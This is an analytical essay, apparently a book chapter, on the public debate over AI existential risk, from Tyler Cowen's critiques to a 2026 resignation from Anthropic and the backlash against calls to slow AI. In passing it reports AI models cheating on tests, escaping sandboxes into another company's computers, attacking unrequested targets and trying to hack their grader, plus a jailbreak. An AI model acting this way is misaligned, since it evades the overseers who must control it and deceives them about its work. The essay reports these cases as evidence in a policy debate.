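A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still think poorly of the people who study it. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has argued since 2023 that people who predict catastrophe neither publish models that others can test nor bet money on their forecasts. He doesn't oppose safety work as such, and his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, has funded some of it.

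### Radical uncertainty

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that printing would bring the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also thought that long arguments about the future push people towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than to see how it holds together.

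Agnosticism alone isn't a reason to go ahead, so Cowen needed another argument. He said that Americans had lived through an unusually calm period, with their country dominant and no radical change in technology, and that this period was ending whatever they did about AI. If America held back, it would face the same upheaval with less benefit, and China might build the technology instead. He saw no hope of an international agreement, and he concluded that "we should take the plunge."

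Scott Alexander answered Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. His post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* reduces Cowen's reasoning to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander counters that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, and few people would find that reassuring.

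Alexander tried three ways of repairing the argument. First, Cowen might have meant that inventions hardly ever kill everybody, so this one probably won't. Alexander countered that, a dozen or so times, a more intelligent species of human ancestor had appeared and the older species had died out. The answer depends on which precedent one picks, and Cowen had not defended his. Second, Cowen might have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so deserves about 1%. By that method, the estimated danger from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another harmless reason for its visit, such as buying uranium. Third, he might have meant that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, because nobody had yet studied the question.

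Alexander was right that ignorance is no reason to feel safe, but he was mistaken to say that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Somebody who knew nothing about AI would then have to give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". These futures exclude one another, yet their probabilities would add up to 150%. Alexander's own estimate of 33% came from years of thinking about the arguments, so he didn't follow the rule himself. He also said little about Cowen's claim that standing still was impossible, though that claim matters more than the probabilities to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down.

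In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that advanced AI would in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made, since its owner could set the equivalent of 100 million top researchers to work on a bioweapon. He noted that the Cold War came close to accidental disaster more than once even though generals knew how to aim their missiles, whereas nobody had a reliable way to control machines smarter than their makers. He agreed with Cowen that America had to stay ahead of China, and he thought a six-month pause would achieve little because companies would spend it preparing a bigger training run. He wanted a crash programme of alignment research, like the one that produced Covid vaccines, and independent auditors to test models before release. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 5% over 20 years.

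Aschenbrenner also pointed out that Cowen had been agnostic before. A year earlier, Cowen had responded to a forecast that human-level AI might come soon by saying that such predictions made his head hurt. AI then improved much as the forecasters had expected, and many of them also worried about controlling it. Their success shows that people can predict some things about a radical technology, which Cowen had denied, though it doesn't make them right about extinction.

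### The missing model

In April 2023 Cowen asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AI is high. Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023) prints the chatbot's reply that no single paper could be called the leading one. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes a broader version of the complaint. People who worry about climate change or Covid can point to models and compare them with data, but Cowen had asked many well-informed people for a model of how AI would end the world and received nothing.

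Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, replied in the comments on Marginal Revolution. In *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), he conceded that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, and that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would help. He was trying to establish that power-seeking AI was a credible hypothesis, and thought most people who found it credible would agree to investigate it.

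Cowen had a fair point about standards, because an argument spread over hundreds of blog posts is hard to check, and its supporters can always say that a critic has missed the important post. Carlsmith's six steps are a kind of model, but their inputs are one person's judgements, and no measurement could have shown his 5% estimate to be wrong. Still, it is too much to expect AI risk models to match climate models, which can be fitted to more than a century of temperature records. No superintelligence has existed yet, so there is no comparable data, and a model with equations but no data would mostly return its author's assumptions.

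By 2026 the field had tested several parts of the argument. Researchers had trained agents that behaved perfectly in training and then pursued the wrong goal, and had found models that recognise tests and cheat on them. The experiments do not give a probability of extinction, but critics can repeat them, which is a large part of what Cowen had asked for.

### The announcement of a death

Financial Advisor's *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* (2024), a reprint of Cowen's Bloomberg column, opens by predicting that people will remember May 2024 as the month the movement died. Cowen was more careful in *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), on his blog Marginal Revolution, where he wrote that safety work would continue but that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement.

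Cowen dated the peak to the pause letter of March 2023, which had not brought about a pause. Since then Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had proposed a federal plan that stressed research and staying ahead of China. The large companies had all released better AI models, and share prices were at record highs. Leading scientists weren't publishing models of doom in *Science* or *Nature*. Even the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, had since published a forecast that AI would raise the world's output only modestly. Cowen expected AI to become safe as earlier technologies had, with people building it, using it and fixing the faults they found.

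Semafor reported on the column on 21 May alongside news from a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies had just made safety commitments. OpenAI was also facing questions about safety after its chief scientist left. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on the safety side, remarked in his weekly newsletter (*AI #65*) that the timing of the claim could hardly have been worse.

For the next 16 months, however, events mostly went as Cowen wanted. His column had named state legislation as the biggest obstacle to AI, and California's SB 1047 was the most important of the bills. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court if their negligence led to mass casualties or similar damage. Cowen had said the bill would require pre-approval, but the version legislators passed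 did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out models for their size and ignored whether they were used in dangerous settings.

*The Past and Future of AI Safety*, published in From the New World and written by an opponent of the bill, calls lawmakers' change of mood that year a "loud rebuttal" to the safety movement. It also notes that the bill's supporters had stopped talking about science fiction and turned to familiar arguments about terrorism and social media. The writer took this as a sign of weakness, though most causes win votes by using familiar arguments.

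The movement then lost the White House's support. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The series of summits had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, and in the same week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

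State politics shifted first. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, as Mowshowitz's *AI #136* reports. In the same period, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on evaluating AI risk. SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue only 72 hours to report an incident and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation.

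Cowen had also written that Washington seemed more interested in accelerating AI than in hindering it. In June 2026, however, the White House used export controls to shut down two of the world's most advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, officials acted after Amazon told them of a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards), and complained that Dario Amodei had not taken their call seriously enough. The models returned on 1 July. The officials' stated worry was the jailbreak, not extinction, so the episode was hardly a victory for the safety movement. But the administration that had sent Vance to Paris had intervened much more harshly than anything in SB 1047.

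Cowen was therefore right that the pause would fail and that politicians would lose interest for a while. He was wrong that the movement was dead, even before it revived in September 2026. People did, however, lose hope that companies would restrain themselves voluntarily. The laws that passed mainly require disclosure, which is easier to support than a halt but less useful if a model turns out to be dangerous.

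The movement is still small, as Transformer, a sympathetic publication, pointed out in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 and notes that AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd. It argues that the movement may need a much broader base to get what it wants.

### AI as normal technology

Radical agnosticism offers no checkable forecast. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) made one in *AI as Normal Technology*, published that April. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society as fast as people and institutions change. A normal technology can still be important, and they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice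 on how to treat it. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks the fundamental question in the whole dispute is whether AI is normal.

The argument depends on distinguishing three things that news coverage often confuses. A language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and diffusion happens as people adopt the product and reorganize their work around it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses the gap between models and products and notes that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Diffusion can take decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little at first, and the large gains came only after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

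Diffusion is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A model may pass a medical exam, but before it can prescribe drugs, somebody has to run trials, change the law, decide who is liable for errors and persuade doctors to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such fields to lag decades behind what AI can do. The delay gives people time to find and correct faults, as LeCun had argued in Toronto. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society more resilient, for example by improving cyber defences, than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

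"AI 2027", which came out in the same month, is the best-known forecast on the other side. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, and Scott Alexander helped with the prose. It tells, month by month, how AI learns to do all the coding at a leading company and then takes over the research. Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, much as Good had imagined, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. The story has two endings, and people survive in only one. From the New World's response, also titled *AI 2027*, quotes the other ending, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Its writer called the forecast more a product of mental illness than of evidence, but his argument against it was the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's, that technologies spread slowly.

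That objection is strong against the prediction that AI will transform hospitals and courts by 2028, but weaker against "AI 2027", in which the most important use of AI is inside the company that makes it. Such a company doesn't need a regulator's permission to let a model run experiments, its staff already know how to use the product, and a failed experiment injures nobody. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether AI research can speed itself up inside a few companies, or whether it too will be held back by slow steps such as building chips and running long experiments.

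Members of both camps later set out their shared views in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). They expected AI to behave like an ordinary tool until much stronger systems appeared. They thought scores on existing benchmarks would probably reach their ceiling by 2028, while AI would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. Since both sides expected these results, neither a high exam score nor a failure at a routine task in 2026 favors one side over the other.

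### How the two forecasts have held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress, where it could be measured, had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the project's own "AI 2027" scenario. The LessWrong version allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

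Outsiders have judged the scenario more favorably than one might expect. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had studied the project's models in 2025 and found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. They also noted that several authors lengthened their timelines during 2025, towards FutureSearch's more cautious view, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened theirs again in early 2026. One of the graders, replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of what the scenario predicted.

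| Prediction | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents improve fast, above all at coding | "AI 2027" | Right about the direction, too fast about the pace |
| AI companies' revenue grows very quickly | "AI 2027" | Ahead of the scenario when last graded |
| Superintelligence around the end of 2027 | "AI 2027" | Not yet due, and its authors expected it later |
| AI changes institutions much more slowly than it improves at tests | "AI as Normal Technology" | Right so far |
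| AI seldom leaves people far behind at intellectual work | "AI as Normal Technology" | Looks wrong in mathematics |
| Ordinary engineering keeps AI under control | "AI as Normal Technology" | In doubt |

Williams reports that Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Proofs are close to an ideal case for AI, because a computer can check every line and nobody has to run a trial or change a law before using the result. The proof is therefore consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, but it counts against their doubt that AI would surpass people by a wide margin at many intellectual tasks.

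The sandbox escapes raise a harder problem for them. They base their confidence about control on familiar methods, such as monitoring a system and limiting what it can reach. OpenAI's models got past such limits and into another company's computers. Engineers can say that they found the flaw and will fix it, which is how normal technologies become safer. The two camps disagree about how long engineers can keep doing this as systems become more capable.

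Narayanan and Kapoor don't want anyone to judge their thesis by a single model. Many readers took up the essay after the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two told these readers that they might have misunderstood it. They are consistent about this, but a thesis about decades of slow change is hard to refute in a year or two. Sceptics make the same complaint about predictions of catastrophe.

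### Betting on the end of the world

Cowen's forecast has moved close to the normal view. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk in which he expected AI to raise annual growth by only about half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. He also thought the technology was here to stay. In August 2026, Cowen wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow its advance.

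That month he told people who fear AI to bet money on their fears. An essay from November 2024, reposted in Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), had already answered this challenge. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen responds to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy but saw a real chance that it would kill everyone. Chivers therefore thought that betting against the market would be either foolish or pointless.

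Cowen suggested that people worried about AI buy put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. An "out-of-the-money" put has a fixed price below today's, so it is cheap and pays only if the market falls a long way. Worriers could keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these puts as insurance. Cowen argued that most disasters would frighten investors well before everyone died, leaving time to cash in the puts. Since few worriers buy them, he suspected that they don't really expect things to be that bad.

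We return to Ruth and Walter, now with a put that pays $1,000 if the market crashes within a year. For simplicity, we assume that Ruth expects any catastrophe to come within that year and without warning, and we ignore interest and risk aversion.

| | Market does well | Market crashes | Extinction | Most they would pay for the put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | 90% | 10% | 0% | $100 |
| Ruth | 81% | 9% | 10% | $100 |

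Walter's figure is 10% of $1,000. Ruth has only a 9% chance of collecting, so it seems that she should offer $90. But if she leaves $100 in the bank instead, there is a 10% chance that she won't be alive to spend it, so the money in the bank is also worth only $90 to her. She loses nothing by swapping one for the other at $100. The general rule is

price = payout × P(crash) ÷ (1 − P(extinction)),

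which for Ruth gives $1,000 × 0.09 ÷ 0.9 = $100. An observer who saw puts selling at $100 couldn't tell whether investors thought like Walter or like Ruth.

Cowen's point about warning signs changes the calculation. Suppose that in half of Ruth's catastrophes the market crashes first and she has time to collect and spend the money. The put then pays in 14% of cases, sudden extinction happens in 5%, and she should offer about $147. So people who expect a crash before the catastrophe have a reason to buy puts, and Cowen may fairly ask why they don't. But Walter would offer the same $147 if he simply thought a crash was 14.7% likely. And Ruth would offer less if she expected AI companies to make enormous profits until shortly before the disaster.

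Fear of extinction should raise interest rates, since people who think they may die soon have less reason to save. But Aschenbrenner's 5% risk over 20 years comes to only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which would be very hard to separate from everything else that affects interest rates, including the growth that AI might bring. For the same reasons, Cowen's observation in 2024 that share prices were at record highs is weak evidence.

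The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* reports that investors turned to puts to protect their gains as AI shares fell. They feared that AI would earn too little, which is nearly the opposite of Ruth's fear. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI Risk* describes how its writer first thought that people worried about AI should be able to bet on it, then changed his mind. A bet needs a market, a date and a way to settle it, and people who don't know when or how a disaster would come can't provide these.

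Matthew Yglesias, a political columnist, answered Cowen from experience in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). He recalled that safety advocates had mostly advised him to buy, and that buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had paid off well. Some advocates recommend out-of-the-money call options, which pay if the market rises sharply. Advocates believe first that AI will become enormously powerful, and second that it might then kill everyone. The first belief matters far more to an investor. In financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" for the safety view that it is not easier to distinguish from optimism about AI.

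Aschenbrenner went furthest in betting on his own forecast. He founded Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, and Cowen says it lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026. The loss reflected AI share prices that month and had no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

### The subculture

Cowen suspects that worriers don't quite believe what they say, while other critics think they believe it much too firmly. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, wrote *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* in September 2026, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic. Karpf (2026) says the warnings from inside AI companies are sincere and not just marketing. But he thinks nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, which he likens to Scientology in Hollywood. Its members share friends, employers and partners. He thinks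 they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions, and he calls them "ideologues", not impartial experts.

Faine Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the case with a hypothetical story about drones. Governments ignore aviation engineers, who worry about drones hitting passenger jets, and pay young bloggers to study the danger of superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The bloggers live in the same shared houses and go to the same parties as the drone companies' employees. Greenwood thinks America is handling AI in much this way, while the public worries about jobs, scams and data centres, and experts in ordinary safety lose their posts.

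Part of this objection is plainly true. The field grew out of a few blogs and one social circle, which worries even sympathetic writers at Transformer, and people who inspect an industry shouldn't live with the people who run it. But Karpf's claim that rationalists don't want governments to intervene is wrong as a generalization. The pause letter asked governments to impose a halt if companies wouldn't agree to one, and safety groups campaigned for SB 1047 while most of the industry opposed it.

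The subculture matters more to people relying on safety researchers' opinions than to people who can check the evidence. If a building inspector with very odd religious views says a beam in your house has cracked, his religion is irrelevant as long as you can look at the beam. If you can't, and five inspectors who all learned the trade from the same odd teacher agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions. Likewise, the number of safety researchers who believe in AI risk is weaker evidence the more alike those researchers are. But people who believe in it because of the coin experiment or the sandbox escapes can examine those directly.

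The surveys also limit how much the social explanation can account for, since Grace's 5% did not depend on respondents who had thought much about the subject. Hinton and Bengio made their names in university laboratories, not on LessWrong, so social ties in Berkeley can't explain why they are worried.

Safety advocates sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but many comforting beliefs are correct, so the post needs other arguments against the essay, and it goes on to offer some.

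Some critics attack the arguments themselves, as the psychologist Steven Pinker did in the autumn of 2026. In the forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a former believer describes spending about a decade convinced that AI was humanity's greatest threat, until the physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity changed their mind. The post rejects the movement's assumptions about prediction and about what it is to be a person, and its case does not depend on the social ties among safety researchers.

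Greenwood's complaint about experience is harder to dismiss than the one about parties. Aviation became safe through decades of investigating crashes and near misses, and the people who did that work know things about reporting, incentives and human error that a gifted mathematician may not. SB 53 and the RAISE Act borrow from that tradition by setting deadlines for reporting incidents.

Karpf doubts the people in AI safety, but he would still slow the AI industry down by fighting the construction of data centres. He expects the industry to make everything worse in its rush towards an imaginary future, and he doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate it. His position is closer to that of the people he calls fanatics than to Cowen's.

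## September to December 2026: a resignation, a call to slow down and the backlash

The debate over AI safety reached a much larger audience in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and the company's chief executive largely agreed with his reasons. Within a week, the US president had called the whole idea a conspiracy.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition made it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They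 did not ask for a slowdown itself, so somebody who doubted that one would ever be necessary could still sign. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that humanity had to slow the race in order to survive.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

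In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but did not call it fake. In Coxon's account, researchers can see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

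The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. His remark about the plan is better evidence than his estimate, which is a personal judgement like any p(doom), because his job puts him in a good position to know whether a plan exists.

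paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, counts 169 million views of Coxon's thread in its first five days, and quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for wanting AI to improve more slowly.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, and I. J. Good described it in the 1960s. Amodei feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

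The other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei described OpenAI's models as a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could do a great deal. He worried that in six to twelve months one might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

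The break-in is well documented, but the figure of six to twelve months is Amodei's own estimate. Some outside evidence about the faster progress arrived in November. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report in which the evaluators at METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". But Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take part of the finding on trust.

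Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading AI company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
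3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. The evaluators matter to the whole plan because a limit on progress means little unless someone can check who is keeping to it.

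Amodei stressed that pacing does not halt training, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that companies had taken enough time over each model. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. Studying them for that purpose would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

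### What the other companies promised

Sam Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman told employees the company was considering slowing down. The week before, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

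Demis Hassabis was more reserved. According to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he had also signed the pause letter in March 2023 and then launched his own AI company that summer, so his agreement is a poor guide to what he will do.

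Of the three, only Altman made a promise that an outsider could later check. Nobody, including Amodei, named a speed.

### Self-interest, alarm and China

Dave Karpf, who had called AI safety researchers ideologues, thought Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes, though he doesn't believe the same of Altman or Musk. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The company had just posted two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic also already did the kind of testing Amodei wanted governments to require, so a law would burden its rivals more. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain.

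Karpf's most detailed objection is to the evaluators. Supervisors can work inside a bank and still restrain it because the law puts them there and the government can fine the bank, whereas METR's staff would be at Anthropic because Anthropic had let them in. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would not be independent if Anthropic's own backers funded them, and that if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

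The objection about pay is a good one, and it would still apply if a law forced companies to admit evaluators. Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments to impose the evaluators on every leading company. That would provide the legal force that Karpf finds missing.

The podcaster Andrew Sharp thought raising the alarm was irresponsible. He has a point, because a warning that AI might take over the internet within a year will frighten many people who cannot check it. But Amodei and Hubinger believed the danger was real, and an executive who expected a catastrophe and kept quiet would be behaving worse. Whether the alarm was irresponsible therefore depends mostly on how good the evidence for the danger is.

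China and the United States objected for opposite reasons. China said the call to slow down was a Cold War tactic. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected it because he thought it would give China an advantage. Trump was objecting to a slowdown by the democracies alone, which would let China catch up, while China was objecting to a slowdown by every country, which would keep America in front. Amodei had given China some grounds for suspicion by promising that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead.

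On 14 September Trump called the premise of the essay a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were a hoax. The accusation is about motives, not how AI systems behave. Three days later, Grech noticed that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed.

### Who was behind the backlash?

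Trump's posts were part of a much wider reaction on X, where people attacked safety advocates as doomers, left-wing activists and front men for large companies. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out where the attacks came from. Tyler Johnston is not a neutral observer, because he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to account. He published the analysis in its outlet, Model Republic.

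Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the message. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One portrayed effective altruism as a "doomer cult", another connected AI safety to the "woke left", and a third attacked METR. A fourth was the ordinary policy argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. People had been making versions of all nine for a long time, and each increased sharply immediately after Coxon resigned.

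Many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry or the government. Johnston names Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry connections. He also names Marc Andreessen's firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the White House, which had shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Other prolific critics had no known ties to the industry. They included a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who regard fears about AI as industry hype.

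Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is a longer example of the backlash, from a group that campaigns against online censorship. It likens AI safety experts to the people who policed disinformation on social media, and complains that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, though that opinion has no bearing on how well METR tests AI models. The foundation fears that METR will become a powerful overseer of the industry, while a critic Karpf quotes thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

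Johnston's analysis is good evidence that people with money or power at stake did much of the posting, but it can't show that anyone organised it. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were major news, and critics who had never met would have posted about them in the same week. Safety advocates presumably posted more that week too, and an opponent could present a chart of their posts as evidence of coordination.

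Another problem is that Johnston searched for hostile phrases, so he was likely to miss someone who wrote calmly that Amodei's second step might break competition law. We therefore can't use his sample to estimate what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. He acknowledges that well-funded groups were also promoting the safety message.

An investigator would need evidence of payments, instructions or shared drafts to prove coordination. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* came closer to proving it in November. It reports that companies or political groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers over more than a year to share articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen,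 his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

This is stronger evidence than a chart of posting times, though most of the payments are still inferred. The campaigns began long before Coxon resigned, so they are not evidence that anyone paid for the reaction to him, and a payment would not make an argument wrong.

### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

The critics, too, alleged a financial motive, saying that AI companies spread fear for profit. Alexander (2026) replied on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He disputed three versions of the claim: that the warnings are advertising, that they are a distraction from plagiarism and water use, and, in the most popular version, that they are a bid for regulatory capture. All three are close to what critics had said about the extinction statement in 2023.

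Alexander thinks all three are clearly false. His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, most of whose respondents were academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn people, and Yoshua Bengio became a campaigner without ever working for a major AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Coxon probably gave up millions. Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks alongside Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

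This refutes the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't quite show that outsiders are just as worried. Alexander's list of worried people is as one-sided as his 2015 list, and the survey figures he quotes don't compare company employees with academics. LeCun is still a useful example of how someone with a fortune in AI can have a reason to be reassuring.

Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. He did not yet work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate instead of racing. The September 2026 essay is recognisably about the same worry. It is very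 hard to believe that he adopted this worry in 2013 to raise the price of shares that went on sale in 2026.

He also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and the autumn's events support him. Anthropic's warnings didn't win the government's favour, and the president called its proposal a conspiracy. The industry wasn't united behind the warnings either, which counts against a joint plan to obtain strict rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each.

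Critics can still make the weaker claim that a sincere belief can serve a firm's interests. In Andreessen's terms, one person can be both a sincere Baptist and a profiteering bootlegger. Amodei may believe everything he writes about the danger and still favour, perhaps without noticing, the measures against it that burden Anthropic least. Karpf makes this kind of criticism, and nothing Amodei said in 2013 answers it.

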